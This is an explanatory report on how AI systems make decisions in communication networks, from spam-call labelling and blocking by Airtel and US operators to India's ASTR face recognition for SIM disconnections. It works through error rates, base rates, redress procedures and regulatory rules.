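# Trust and accountability when AI runs communication networks

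## What AI does in communication networks, and what it means to trust it

Telephone, mobile and internet networks depend on many small decisions: which phone may connect, which one transmits next, which traffic goes first, which incoming call looks like fraud, which piece of equipment is about to fail. Engineers used to write the rules for these decisions by hand. Operators, the companies that run the networks and sell service on them, now leave a growing share of the decisions to artificial intelligence. Most of it is machine learning, software that learns statistical patterns from past examples. This software can affect whether a call gets through, and the caller and the recipient usually have no way of knowing that software made a decision.

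### The path of one call

When a dental clinic calls a patient from a mobile phone to move an appointment, the clinic is the caller. The clinic and the patient are both subscribers, meaning that each has a contract with an operator, perhaps with different operators.

The clinic may have had to prove its identity to get its number. AI can do part of that check by comparing an applicant's face with the photograph on an identity document. The network runs a separate check when the phone connects, which needs no AI. *Chapter 3* of an online textbook on 5G networks describes the sequence. The SIM card holds a secret key. The phone reaches a nearby base station over a temporary radio link, the base station forwards the request to the core network (the operator's central systems), and the core and the phone authenticate each other. The phone gets an encrypted channel only after that. This check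 identifies the SIM card but does not show who is holding the phone.

In the radio access network, the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio, all the phones near a base station compete for the same spectrum. A program called a scheduler divides that spectrum among them from moment to moment. Lee, in *Responsible AI for telecom*, a 2023 white paper from the equipment maker Nokia, describes the usual compromise, proportional-fair scheduling, which carries as much total traffic as possible while giving every user at least a minimal service. Lee expects AI to replace such algorithms and argues that it must preserve this fairness. AI has already taken over some related controls. Ericsson's *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward, to tilt antennas and to save energy by activating antennas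 only when traffic requires them.

The clinic's call, which in a modern network is a stream of data packets, then passes through the core. The core tracks which base station serves the phone, records usage for billing and enforces the operator's policies. It can also inspect traffic for flows that need special treatment and give them a channel with a different priority. A trained classifier can identify these flows. If the classifier mistook the call for a file download, the call might queue behind other traffic and the speech would break up.

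AI is easiest to notice when the call has to reach the patient. In the United States, operators vouch for the calling number by exchanging digital signatures. The US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026), notes that these signatures feed into the "analytics engines" used to decide whether to label or block a call. An engine scores the call for signs of spam. Depending on the score, the patient's phone rings as usual, rings with a warning such as "Scam Likely", or stays silent.

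Operators also use AI for predictive maintenance, which means looking for signs of trouble in equipment before it breaks. *AI Predictive Maintenance in Telecom 2026* (Shabeer, 2026) names AT&T, NTT DOCOMO, China Mobile and Deutsche Telekom among the operators doing this to reduce outages, technician visits and repair costs.

### How far operators have gone by 2026

AI in telecoms has advanced since June 2023, when BEREC (2023), the body of European telecoms regulators, judged that most AI systems in the sector were still in development. CRN Asia's *Telecom firms increasing AI spending and automation, NVIDIA survey reveals* summarises a 2026 survey by the chipmaker NVIDIA, in which 54% of organisations used AI for planning, deploying and optimising networks, 17 percentage points more than a year before. NVIDIA sells AI chips to this market, as RCR Wireless News' *Nvidia State of AI in Telecommunications*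 points out, so the figure deserves some caution. de Looper (2026), in *Telecom AI Gap*, reports a finding from the IT services company HCLTech that only 25% of operators are ready to scale up AI. The two figures can both be right, since an operator can use AI somewhere in network planning without being ready to run it across the whole network.

AI agents, which plan steps and use tools to carry them out, are less established. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) found that most uses of agents in the industries it oversees were at the prototype stage, and in June it still listed agents that optimise and maintain networks as a potential future use. The industry's longer-term aim is the autonomous network, in which software detects conditions, decides what to do and acts with little or no human approval. Operators grade their progress towards this aim in levels.

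Operators use AI in their networks mainly to cut costs. In *Network Transformation 2026*, a GSMA Intelligence survey of network executives, 85% of operators named lower running costs as a priority for AI, almost three times the share that named new services. Saving money often goes with better service, as when a fault is repaired before it causes an outage. But it can also make service worse, as when an antenna is switched off to save power while someone nearby needs it.

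### Who is involved, and why users see so little

The clinic's call involves more companies than the two operators. A vendor supplies an operator with equipment, software or AI models. A specialist firm that provides the model can be called a model supplier, and operators normally use one for spam labelling. According to Built In's *How Do Phones Identify Potential Spam Calls?*, AT&T works with Hiya, Verizon with TNS and T-Mobile with First Orion. The clinic may have no contract with any of these three suppliers, and may never have heard of the one whose score put a warning on its call.

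Even a company in the trade can find it hard to learn why calls are labeled as spam. Commsrisk's *Are Big US Robocall Analytics Firms Wrongly Labeling Legitimate Calls as Spam?* quotes an established American business that tried to find out why its customer's calls carried spam labels. The business learned of the analytics firms through repeated Google searches, and its account teams at AT&T and Verizon had no idea what was going on. This is one complaint from one side, but Hiya, a model supplier, concedes the general point. Its *From black box to clarity*, which announces a free service for looking up a number's label, calls the earlier situation "a black box".

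Radio decisions are even more hidden. Operators have historically bought each part of the network as a closed product from a single vendor, and vendors treat their scheduling algorithms as intellectual property. Subscribers notice only a slow connection and cannot tell whether the cause is a weak signal, a crowded cell or an unfair scheduler, so they have nothing specific to complain about.

These decisions are also hard to avoid. National Law Review explains that the FCC lets operators block calls by default on the basis of "any reasonable analytics", and that blocking includes sending a call straight to voicemail without a ring. Customers may opt out, but when a clinic's call to a patient is blocked, the customer is the patient, who never learns that the clinic rang. The clinic has no say in whether its calls are blocked.

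Regulators do not examine each of these systems in advance. Ofcom regulates outcomes and lets companies choose their technology, so they may deploy AI without its approval if they are confident they can do so responsibly. As a result, operators do not have to wait for permission, and much of the evidence about how a system behaves stays with them and their suppliers.

### The main terms

Bias is a systematic difference in errors or service between groups of users that has no good justification. The last condition matters because signal strength naturally varies with location. A phone at the edge of a cell gets a weaker signal than one beside the mast, and slower service there may be nobody's fault. Lee warns about a clearer case of bias, a network planning tool that disadvantages particular neighbourhoods.

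An explanation is an account of which inputs or internal steps led an AI system to a decision. In Ericsson's example, an engineer asks when the software tilts an antenna upwards and learns that it does so when the cell has good signal quality and high throughput (the amount of data getting through). This helps an engineer spot a model that has learned something absurd. It would do little for a subscriber whose call dropped, because it describes a general pattern and doesn't explain a particular decision. Ericsson also warns against simply asking a language model to explain its own output, because the explanation can be as unreliable as the output.

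Accountability is a duty to explain a decision, correct it and bear the consequences if it was wrong. If maintenance software shuts down a healthy base station, someone has to find out why, switch it back on and cover the cost. Lee asks who that should be when one company supplied the model, another the training data and a third the device that collected the inputs, and advises settling this before deployment.

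Liability is a narrower concept, meaning a legal duty to compensate for harm. Countries' laws differ on who bears this duty, and contracts can also create it. For example, a business may buy a "network slice", a portion of the network with guaranteed performance, and Ericsson notes that a missed guarantee leads to a penalty payment.

Redress is a procedure by which an affected person can have a wrong decision corrected. American operators that block calls must offer one. Callers cannot use it until they know that their calls are being blocked and who is blocking them, as the trade body Cloud Communications Alliance points out in *The FCC requires blocking notification using SIP code 603*. The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025), a rule with a general effective date of 25 March 2026, therefore requires operators to send back the signalling code 603+ when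 they block a call because of analytics. A regulator does not itself provide redress. Ofcom, for instance, can enforce consumer law but has no power to resolve an individual's complaint about a telecoms company.

Trust in a system is justified when evidence about how the system behaves supports relying on it. Ofcom speaks of the "right level of trust" because too much leads people to accept harmful or misleading output, and too little puts them off services that would help them. Ericsson's energy-saving software shows what the evidence might look like. Before the software went live in a customer's network, engineers examined which inputs drove its choices, and afterwards they checked whether it behaved as expected. This reasonable procedure gave the operator grounds for trust, but subscribers saw none of this evidence. The account is Ericsson's description of its own product and includes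 no error figures.

### Counting errors in 100 calls

A spam filter can let spam through or block legitimate calls, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often it makes each error. In an invented example, 10 of 100 incoming calls are spam and 90 are legitimate.

| | Filter flags the call | Filter lets the call through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Legitimate | 4 | 86 | 90 |
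| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The 4 legitimate calls that the filter flagged are false positives; the clinic's call might be among them. The 2 spam calls it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged calls that were spam, here 8 ÷ 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of spam calls that the filter caught, here 8 ÷ 10, or 80%.

The filter classified 94 out of 100 calls correctly, so an operator could advertise it as 94% accurate, even though a third of the calls it flagged were legitimate. A stricter threshold for flagging would usually flag fewer legitimate calls but let more spam through, so somebody has to make a non-technical judgment about which error matters more.

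Precision also depends on how common spam is. If the same filter screens 1,000 calls of which only 10 are spam, it still catches 8, but it also flags about 44 of the 990 legitimate calls, and precision falls to roughly 15%. A precision figure measured on one network or in one month may not hold for another.

Totals like those in the table can also hide bias. If 30 of the 90 legitimate calls came from small clinics, and 3 of the 4 false positives were among those calls, clinics would face a false-positive rate of 10%, compared with under 2% for everyone else.

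Another difficulty is that the table relies on someone knowing which calls are spam. Hiya writes that consumer sentiment ultimately determines how calls are labelled, so a business that calls in good faith but too often may be labelled spam. Whether that label is a false positive depends on whether "spam" means fraudulent or merely unwelcome.

### Three kinds of failure

When a network decision harms someone, the fault may lie in the model, in the software around it or in the way people used it. Each kind of fault needs a different remedy, and a different party may be accountable for it.

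A model decides wrongly when it receives sound inputs, runs as designed and still gives a bad answer, as with the 4 flagged calls. The cause may be training data that is corrupt or unlike the calls the filter now screens. Better data or a different threshold can help.

Software around a working model can also fail. A spam filter needs a supply of fresh data, a program that loads the model and another that acts on the score. If a data file arrives in the wrong format and the loading program crashes, calls may fail even though the model would have scored every call correctly. Retraining the model would not fix this, and precision and recall, measured on test calls, would not reveal the problem.

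Operators may also rely on AI for more than it was tested to do. An operator might test a score as grounds for a warning label and later use it to disconnect phone numbers. Each error then does more harm, even though the error rate is the same. The test may also have been too artificial from the start. Good results in simulation are weak grounds for giving an AI model control of a live network, and Tahboub, Bodige and Tipping (2026) report in *Challenges and Opportunities in the Transition from 5G to 6G Networks* that the models they reviewed for the next generation of mobile networks had run only in simulation. Their short survey covers selected papers and is not a guide to commercial products.

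Ericsson links limited testing of AI agents partly to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it. One safeguard is to require human approval before a dangerous action, but Ericsson concedes that this is impractical when the system acts faster than a person can follow. For those cases, it recommends fixed rules enforced outside the AI. For example, a rule could prevent any program from switching off the last antenna covering an area, regardless of the model's output.

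## Spam labels and blocked calls: Airtel and the United States

Bharti Airtel, one of India's largest mobile operators, began using an AI system in September 2024 to warn subscribers about spam calls and texts. American operators mostly buy this kind of service from outside suppliers. US rules give blocked callers a way to complain, and the procedure for callers whom a filter misjudges is more developed there than in India, although the use of such a system is better documented in India.

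### How Airtel scores a call

For each call, a network already records which number rang which, when, for how long, and from what SIM card, device and area. Airtel's system processes more than a trillion call and message records a day and looks for patterns in how each number is used. GSMA's *Airtel use case* (2025), a short account from the mobile operators' trade body, lists the main signals: how often a number calls or texts, its ratio of incoming to outgoing traffic, how often its SIM card or device changes, and signs of automated dialling or an odd geographic spread. GSMA's *Bharti Airtel* adds call duration. The system weighs more than 250 parameters, according to *Airtel flags 71 billion spam calls since AI filter rollout*.

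The system then compares this behaviour with known spam patterns. Airtel explains in its comments to the Indian regulator, *Response to Draft TCCCP (3rd Amendment) Regulations, 2026* (2026), that the results are probabilities with varying levels of confidence. If the resemblance is close enough, the recipient sees a warning that the call is suspected spam and decides whether to answer. For text messages, the system also checks any links against a database of malicious ones.

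None of these accounts gives the weight of each signal or the score at which a warning appears. This secrecy is reasonable, since a spammer who knew the threshold could stay just below it. But it also prevents a mislabelled business from checking why it was labelled. The business can only guess, for example, that it made too many calls in one morning.

### Were the calls labelled or blocked?

Airtel told the regulator in April 2026 that its system had "blocked" more than 82.5 billion spam calls in a year and a half. Earlier announcements used other verbs, such as "flagged", for what looks like the same running total. TelecomTalk's *Airtel Says Flagged 8 Billion Spam Calls with AI Solution* covers the first two and a half months.

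| Period | Calls | Verb | Average per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 2.5 months from launch | 8 billion | flagged | about 107 million | TelecomTalk |
| Launch to January 2026 | 71 billion | identified | about 145 million | *Airtel flags 71 billion spam calls since AI filter rollout* |
| 1.5 years to April 2026 | 82.5 billion | blocked | about 150 million | Airtel |

The daily averages come from simple division. The last figure should be well below the others if Airtel blocked only the worst of the calls it flagged, but it isn't. GSMA reports 2.4 billion calls a day, so 150 million is about 6% of all traffic. Airtel said it was flagging the same share in its first months, according to bharatnet.in's *Airtel Reports Blocking 8 Billion Spam Calls Using AI Technology*, though its headline already describes the flagged calls as blocked.

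Subscribers' behavior provides better evidence. TelecomTalk reports that in the first months Airtel alerted 252 million users, and the number of customers answering spam calls fell 12%. These calls must have rung, because nobody can answer a call that the network has blocked.

Some accounts suggest that Airtel blocks spam calls rather than just labelling them. GSMA's *Airtel* describes a system that intercepts fraud before a call connects, but a warning on a ringing phone also comes before the call connects. Other GSMA accounts say Airtel blocks 1.17 million spammers a day. This cannot mean disconnecting their lines, because all Indian operators together barred or disconnected only about 124,000 numbers and lines for spam between July and September 2026, according to figures in *TRAI cracks down on spam calls* (Mehta, 2026). Airtel does block harmful websites, more than 187,000 by GSMA's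 count, which may be partly why these accounts also describe calls as blocked. The 82.5 billion figure is best read as a count of warnings.

### How many warnings are wrong

Airtel has claimed 97% accuracy for its call detection without saying which rate this measures. The figure implies very different results for legitimate callers depending on the rate.

Suppose 60 of every 1,000 calls are spam, and the system correctly identifies 97% of spam calls and 97% of legitimate calls.

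| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 58 | 2 | 60 |
| Legitimate | 28 | 912 | 940 |
| Total | 86 | 914 | 1,000 |

The system catches 97% of 60 spam calls, or about 58. It also flags 3% of 940 legitimate calls, or about 28. So about 28 of its 86 warnings, or a third, are wrong. This happens because the base rate, the share of calls that are spam, is low. Legitimate calls outnumber spam by more than fifteen to one.

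If 97% is instead the precision, only 3 warnings in 100 are wrong. Over 82.5 billion warnings, that makes about 2.5 billion mistakes rather than about 27 billion. If 97% is the share of all calls classified correctly, it is unimpressive, because with 6% spam, a filter that never flagged anything would be right 94% of the time.

Airtel's own flagging rates allow a rough check. The system flagged 6% of calls in its first months, and GSMA later put the share at 4%. The share of calls flagged may differ from the share that is spam. If the system wrongly flagged 3% of legitimate calls, the 4% figure would mean that only about 1% of calls were spam and roughly three warnings in four were wrong. The 3% assumption fails for text messages. Airtel flags 1.5% of them, and wrongly flagging 3% of legitimate messages would by itself produce more flags than that. Airtel probably wrongly flags far fewer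 than 3% of legitimate calls, and its 97% probably measures something else, but only a measured rate could confirm this.

Airtel has not given an error rate where it would be most useful. It tells the regulator that false positives happen, particularly with "legitimate high-volume usage", but does not say how often. GSMA's accounts give the volume of spam caught but no error rate.

An average would also hide how the mistakes are distributed among callers. The system judges a phone number by its behaviour, so a number that looks suspicious on Monday morning will probably still look suspicious that afternoon. The 28 wrong warnings in the example are therefore unlikely to be spread evenly over 940 callers. They might all fall on two or three people, and hardly anyone would answer their calls.

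### Callers who look like spammers

Airtel's list of signals suggests who those callers are. A clinic confirming tomorrow's appointments makes dozens of calls in an hour and receives few. Its calls are short, and Airtel says 43% of spam calls are extremely short, often lasting less than 10 seconds. A reporter working on a story calls strangers across the country, many of whom hang up or never answer. A small repair firm may move one SIM card between handsets, depending on who is on duty, and call new customers every day.

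These are inferences from the signals, since no published account gives error counts by type of caller. They suggest a bias against people whose job is to call strangers. Large companies face the same risk but have more ways to avoid it. GSMA reports that Airtel saw the danger to legitimate businesses and in May 2025 launched Business Name Display, which shows the company's name on the recipient's screen. The service covers "thousands of business numbers". The Cellular Operators Association of India counts about 280,000 businesses and other organisations that generate the country's automated commercial traffic (COAI, 2026), so most of them probably don't have the service.

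One wrong label does modest harm. If a label deters people from answering a clinic's calls as much as it does spam calls, the 12% fall in answering implies that the clinic loses about one in eight of the calls patients would have answered. A missed reminder is an irritation, but a missed call about a test result could be serious, and the clinic would not know why the patient had not picked up.

### The case for filtering hard

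When spam calls get through without a warning, people can lose a lot of money. In its 2025 order on call blocking, the FCC cites a median loss of $1,480 for Americans defrauded by phone, and total losses of $850 million in 2023. It estimates that illegal and unwanted calls cost consumers $13.5 billion a year. India recorded over 1.7 million cybercrime complaints in the first nine months of 2024, with losses above $1.2 billion. In the worked example, switching off the filter would remove the warning from 28 legitimate calls and 58 spam calls.

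According to Indian government data cited by GSMA, financial losses from cybercrime on Airtel's network fell by 68.7%, and cybercrime itself fell by 14.3%. It is hard to say how much of this the spam warnings achieved, because Airtel began blocking fraudulent websites in the same period and the figures have no comparison group. Fraudsters may also have moved to other channels. Airtel quotes an estimate that 86% of fraud attempts in India have shifted to internet calling and messaging apps, a shift that would lower losses on its network whether or not the filter worked. A separate claim that Airtel's users encounter 70% fewer scams than users of other networks does include a comparison, but subscribers of different operators may differ in other ways.

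Even if the reported figures are heavily discounted, warnings on this scale have probably spared many people a costly mistake. Because recipients can still answer, an operator can defend a low threshold for a warning more easily than for a block. A block takes the decision away from both caller and recipient, and American rules focus their protections on blocking.

### What a blocked caller can do in the United States

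The FCC's rules protect a call recipient's operator from liability under the Communications Act if it blocks the call based on "reasonable analytics" and meets certain conditions. The analytics must take caller authentication into account and treat callers without discrimination, customers must be able to opt out, and callers must have free access to a complaints procedure. This protection makes operators more willing to block calls. It also means that a business whose number is wrongly blocked has little chance of compensation under communications law, though it might try a claim under general liability law.

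The business instead gets a dispute procedure. An operator that blocks calls must name a point of contact and give the caller a status update within 24 hours. The rules also give emergency calls special protection. Subscribers can ask for a list of the calls their operator has blocked, so a patient who suspects the clinic has been ringing can check.

For years, the hard part of fixing a wrong block was finding out which company to contact. A call may cross several networks, any of which might have blocked it. TCN, a company that handles business calls, told the FCC that diagnosing a single wrong block took 10 to 20 hours of investigation and outreach. Few small firms would spend that long on it, even if they knew a block was the problem.

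The 2025 order deals with this through the numbered codes that networks return when a call fails. These codes are part of the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), the standard that modern networks use to set up calls. Code 603 had long meant "Decline", so a caller could not tell whether a network had blocked the call or a person had declined it. The new code, 603+, returns the words "Network Blocked", along with required text fields that attribute the block to analytics and give contact details for complaints. Every operator along the route must pass the code back.

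Some callers' groups preferred a different code, 608, which software can recognise by its number alone. The FCC rejected it because operators using 608 left out the optional data card that identifies the blocking company. Adding the card could have taken years. The 603+ code builds on one already in use, and AT&T had installed 603+ in much of its network before the order. The FCC made 603+ the only permitted notice for analytics-based blocking on internet-based networks and gave operators 12 months to adopt it.

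The notice doesn't always reach the caller in full. On older telephone networks the equivalent signal is just the number 21, and when a call crosses from one type of network to the other, the notice may come back as a plain 603. Callers also need equipment that can read the new text. The FCC expects most high-volume callers to upgrade theirs, but a clinic calling from an ordinary mobile phone will see only what its operator chooses to show. The notice includes an address for complaints but not which pattern of calls looked suspicious.

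### A wrong label triggers no notice

The 603+ code doesn't help a caller whose calls are mislabelled but not blocked, because it only reports that an operator has blocked a call. A call marked "Scam Likely" still rings, and when the recipient ignores it, the caller's equipment registers an ordinary unanswered call. The order explicitly limits the notice to analytics-based blocking, which also excludes calls that operators block because the number is on a list of numbers that should never place calls.

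The TRACED Act, the robocall law on which the FCC based the notice, has the same limit, since it requires transparency and effective redress only for erroneous blocking. A business with a bad label has to learn of it from a customer, a drop in answer rates, or a supplier's lookup service. The FCC considered requiring the caller's name to appear alongside the sign that a number is authenticated, which could have helped, but decided this was premature because existing name databases are unreliable and newer tools are not ready.

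If callers were automatically notified of labels, spammers would also learn at once which of their numbers to abandon. Consumer groups have already warned the FCC about callers who rent numbers to evade blocking and labelling. But the same objection applies to 603+, which the FCC adopted anyway. Operators could also limit label notices to businesses that have proved their identity.

### A public scorecard for blocking

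The FCC took up the missing error rates in September 2026, when one of its bureaus proposed to publicly rate operators on how well they protect customers from illegal robocalls. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026) suggests measuring both what an operator does, such as offering tools to label or block calls, and the results, such as how many complaints it attracts, what share of calls it blocks, and how often it blocks a legitimate call (its false-positive rate).

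Publishing that last number would be new, and the FCC does not yet know where to get it. It asks for "the best sources of data on erroneous blocking", whether analytics companies might supply data, and whether that data would be unbiased. The scorecard would create no new duties for operators, and the proposal includes no new data collection. An operator that has never measured its wrong blocks would have no data to provide. Complaint counts would not be an adequate substitute, because many callers never learn that their calls were blocked.

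The proposed measure has two further problems. First, it covers blocks but not labels, although an operator could earn credit for labelling calls. An operator might therefore improve its score by labelling aggressively, since wrong labels would not count against it. Second, it does not account for the base rate, the share of calls that are spam. A false-positive rate of 3% looks excellent on a scorecard, but in the worked example a filter with that rate is wrong one in three times it acts. Readers would also need to know the filter's precision.

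Comments were due by 22 September and replies by 2 October. The FCC also asked whether operators should be able to review and dispute their ratings before publication, an opportunity callers do not have before their calls are labelled.

### What India does with flagged senders

India has moved faster towards punishing senders based on AI flags. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) used to rely on complaints, and operators acted against a sender only after five separate complaints. This was slow, since a spammer can reach thousands of people before five of them report it. In February 2026 TRAI issued a direction ordering operators to detect spam with AI across their networks. DSCI summarises the direction as a remedy for the limits of a complaint-driven system.

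Draft rules followed on 13 March (TRAI, *Consultation on Draft Telecom Commercial Communications Customer Preference (Third Amendment) Regulations, 2026*, 2026). Under them, flagged senders could lose all their connections, even those never used for spam (PSU Watch, *TRAI proposes disconnecting pesky callers' services based on telcos' AI spam alerts*). No subscriber would need to complain. Repeat violators could also have their devices blocked (Telangana Today, *Trai proposes disconnection for AI-flagged spam numbers*, 2026).

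Airtel, whose system would supply many of the flags, objected. It asked TRAI to limit enforcement to high-confidence cases with corroborating evidence, and to have the industry agree on what counts as high confidence. Airtel pointed out that people in India use their mobile connections to reach banking, payments and government services, so a wrongful suspension can do serious damage. It preferred another proposal in the draft, which would let operators act after three complaints instead of five if AI had already flagged the number. That would have kept some human confirmation in the process. Airtel's argument is sound, though it also had an interest in making it, since wrongful suspensions would flood its call centres with complaints.

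TRAI issued the final rules in September 2026. Kumar, in *Trai Orders Telecom Firms To Act Against AI-Flagged Spammers Without Consumer Complaints*, sets out the sequence:

1. The operator that receives a suspected spam call reports it within two hours to the operator where the call began.
2. The originating operator identifies the sender from its customer records and tells the other operators within one business day.
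3. All operators check whether the sender has used other connections on their networks in the previous 10 days.
4. If five or more numbers linked to the sender were flagged in that time, operators block outgoing service on all the sender's connections for 15 days.
5. For repeated violations, operators disconnect the sender for a year and blacklist it.

The five-number requirement protects the smallest callers, such as a reporter with one phone or a clinic with two lines, because they have too few numbers to meet it. It gives less protection to a hospital with ten lines. Staff use all the lines in the same way, for appointment calls, so whatever makes one look like spam will probably make the others look like spam too. If each line had an independent 3% chance of a wrong flag, the chance of five or more wrong flags would be about 5 in a million, but the shared pattern of use probably makes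 it higher.

Some of the new rules define spam instead of relying on a guess. Automated calls with a recorded voice must carry a declaration, and Prokerala's *TRAI tightens spam rules, mandates pre-declaration for robocalls* (2026) reports that calls without it count as spam. If a clinic's reminder software omits the declaration, its calls are spam under this rule even when patients welcome them, but the clinic can find out what it did wrong.

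TRAI also protects certain callers by their numbers. It reserves the 1600 series for banks, other financial institutions and government agencies, and the 140 series for promotional calls from registered telemarketers. India TV News' *TRAI says apps cannot block calls from 1600 and 140 number series* (2026) explains that call-filtering apps may not block or label calls from either series, though people can still filter them on their own phones. Oddly, this protects registered telemarketers from spam labels but not a clinic that calls from an ordinary mobile number. TRAI has begun to extend a similar series, 1601, to selected businesses outside finance. Airtel complained in April that some apps kept labelling the protected calls despite TRAI's instructions.

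Deccan Chronicle's *TRAI Tightens Anti-Spam Rules, Brings AI-based Detection, Automated Calls Under Framework* (2026) reports that the final rules introduce an appeal for consumers. Under the draft rules, people who had reported spam and were unhappy with the operator's response could appeal to a senior manager at the same operator. A hospital whose lines were cut off because of AI flags has a different grievance and would need a different route. Airtel resisted even the consumer appeal, arguing that operators had no common system for handling it.

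COAI went further and disputed TRAI's power to hear appeals or penalise operators. It argues that operators are intermediaries, which carry what others send and so cannot be accountable for spam. This argument has some force when an operator fails to stop a spammer, but much less when the operator's own software puts a warning on a legitimate call, because the warning comes from the operator.

The first enforcement figures do not show how the new rules are working. Mehta reports that between July and September 2026, AI systems flagged 19.9 billion suspected spam communications, and consumers filed about 1.5 million complaints. Operators barred 110,325 numbers and lines from outgoing service for 15 days and disconnected another 13,777 for a year. TRAI issued the new rules less than two weeks before the quarter ended, so most of these penalties were probably based on complaints. Mehta does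 not break the penalties down by cause or say how many operators later reversed.

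## Face recognition and disconnected phone numbers in India

India's spam rules are based on how a phone number is used. The Department of Telecommunications, which licenses the country's operators, also looks for fraud in the photographs people supply when they buy a SIM card. By February 2026, operators had disconnected more than 8.8 million numbers flagged by the department's face recognition system, ASTR, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Union Minister Shri Jyotiraditya Scindia highlights measures undertaken through Digital Intelligence Platform* (2026). A wrong disconnection does more harm than a wrong spam label, because the subscriber loses calls, mobile data and the one-time codes that banks send by text.

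### From a photograph to a suspect number

Criminals use forged or borrowed identity documents to buy SIM cards so that nobody can trace the phone numbers to them. In May 2023 police in Punjab said they had blocked 180,000 such cards, The Hindu reports. About 500 of them were registered with one person's photograph but different names and addresses, so comparing names would never have connected them.

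Each operator can see only the SIM cards it issued, so the department matches people across operators by face and personal details, on what it calls a "best-effort basis". Aadhaar, the identity number most Indians have, would be a simpler way to match them, but the department says the law does not allow it to store Aadhaar numbers for this purpose, according to ThePrint's *India's biometric SIM issuing system to be implemented by December* (2026).

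ASTR uses the operators' subscriber records, including photographs, which the Department of Telecommunications told them in 2012 to share. It turns each photograph into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the face. Photographs of the same person should give more similar vectors than photographs of different people. According to the department's undated web page *ASTR*, the software can also handle tilted heads, varied skin tones, and turbans, scarves or burqas that hide part of the face.

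ASTR then groups similar faces and compares the names and documents within each group. Its "fuzzy" matching tolerates small differences in spelling, so "Suresh Kumar" and "Suresh Kumaar" would probably count as one name. A group looks suspicious if one face appears under several names, birth dates or addresses, or if one person holds more than the national limit of nine numbers (six in Jammu and Kashmir, Assam and the north-east). The department sends the suspect numbers to the operators, which have to check the users' identities again.

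The Hindu reports that ASTR treats two faces as similar at a 97.5% match. This is the threshold for how alike the faces must be, not the share of matches that are correct. Like Airtel's 97%, it is easy to mistake for an accuracy figure.

### How a subscriber keeps a flagged number

Communications Today's *DoT undertaking Proof of Concept of DIU* sets out the December 2021 procedure for this second check, called re-verification. The subscriber supplies a photograph and an identity document, and someone authorised by the operator compares them with the existing records. The subscriber can use any approved document, not only the one they used to buy the SIM card.

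The number keeps working at first, to spare "genuine users flagged inadvertently". If the subscriber has not passed the check, the operator cuts off outgoing calls and data within 30 days of the first notice, cuts off incoming service within 45 days, and disconnects the number within 60. It has to keep reminding the subscriber and explain why it is restricting the service. People who are roaming abroad, in hospital or physically disabled get another 30 days at each stage. For numbers that police or banks have reported, the deadlines are 5, 10 and 15 days, with no extension. A subscriber who fails the comparison loses the number at once.

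A caller wrongly labelled as spam gets none of this. The weak point of the process is that subscribers have to respond. Some will sensibly ignore a demand by text message for a photograph and an identity document, under threat of disconnection, because it looks a lot like the frauds that ASTR is meant to stop.

### What the disconnection figures mean

The department says ASTR has analysed 1.34 billion connections. The running totals of flagged and disconnected numbers come from the department's web page, the Press Information Bureau's statement, a December 2023 report by the news site MediaNama, answers to Parliament in Rediff's *Telcos Disconnect 73 Lakh Mobile Connections* (2024) and the records of the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2025), and a minister's speech in IANS's *Govt disconnects over 82 lakh fraudulent mobile connections via ASTR* (2026). This section converts figures that Indian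 sources give in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million).

| Date | Flagged | Disconnected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 6.7 million | 5.5 million | MediaNama |
| Undated, probably early 2024 | 6.7 million | 5.9 million | Department of Telecommunications |
| August 2024 | 8.1 million | 7.3 million | Rediff |
| March 2025 | not given | 7.8 million | Rajya Sabha |
| February 2026 | not given | over 8.8 million | Press Information Bureau |
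| October 2026 | not given | over 8.2 million | IANS |

By August 2024, operators had disconnected 7.3 million of the flagged numbers, or 90%. This percentage doesn't measure ASTR's precision, because it can't be assumed that all the disconnected numbers were fraudulent or that the remaining 800,000 were false positives.

The government describes the disconnected numbers as having failed re-verification, but under the 2021 procedure an operator also disconnects anyone who hasn't completed the check after 60 days. That group would include people who never saw the messages or distrusted them, and people who had stopped using a spare SIM card and didn't care about losing it. A daughter using a number that her father bought may fail because her face doesn't match his record. An honest customer could also fail if a shop attached the wrong photograph to the application. The published totals do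 not separate people who failed the face comparison from people who never attempted it.

The 800,000 numbers that stayed connected are just as mixed. Some belonged to people whom ASTR had wrongly matched. The first two rows of the table suggest that others were still waiting for a result, since the flagged total is the same in both but the disconnected total is 400,000 higher in the second. Some fraudsters presumably pass re-verification too, because it confirms who holds a number but not what that person does with it. Someone who lends a genuine identity to a criminal gang can therefore keep the number.

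IANS's *Govt disconnects over 88 lakh suspicious mobile connections to tackle cyber frauds* (2026) repeated the total of 8.8 million in July, but the minister gave a figure 600,000 lower in October. He may have used an old number. If operators had instead restored 600,000 connections, that would be the best available evidence about ASTR's mistakes. The reported speech contains no explanation for the difference.

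### Lookalikes among 1.34 billion photographs

Face recognition can work very well for unlocking a phone, which takes one comparison, and still produce a great many errors in a national database, because ASTR has to compare each face with all the others.

The false-match rate is the chance that the software takes photographs of two different people for the same person. Suppose it is one in a million, an assumed figure, since ASTR's real rate is not public. If the software searches for one face among 1.34 billion images, the expected number of wrong matches is

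1,340,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,340.

If one in a million comparisons produced a wrong match, an honest subscriber would be grouped with about 1,340 strangers before any other check. The whole database has about 900 million billion possible pairs of images, so the same error rate would produce about 900 billion wrong pairs.

ASTR flagged only 6.7 million numbers, or 0.5% of those it analysed, so it must use a much stricter test than this. But even a false-match rate of one in 100 billion would produce about 9 million wrong pairs, involving up to 18 million images. That is more than the system has ever flagged. Either its matching is even more accurate than that, or other checks remove most of the wrong matches.

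Comparing names helps rule out false face matches in only one of ASTR's two tasks. When the system looks for a person who holds too many numbers under one name, a stranger with a similar face will usually have a different name and be excluded. When it looks for forged identities, however, a different name is what makes the match suspicious. Two strangers who look alike but have different names, birth dates and addresses look the same in the records as one fraudster with two sets of papers, so comparing names cannot clear them.

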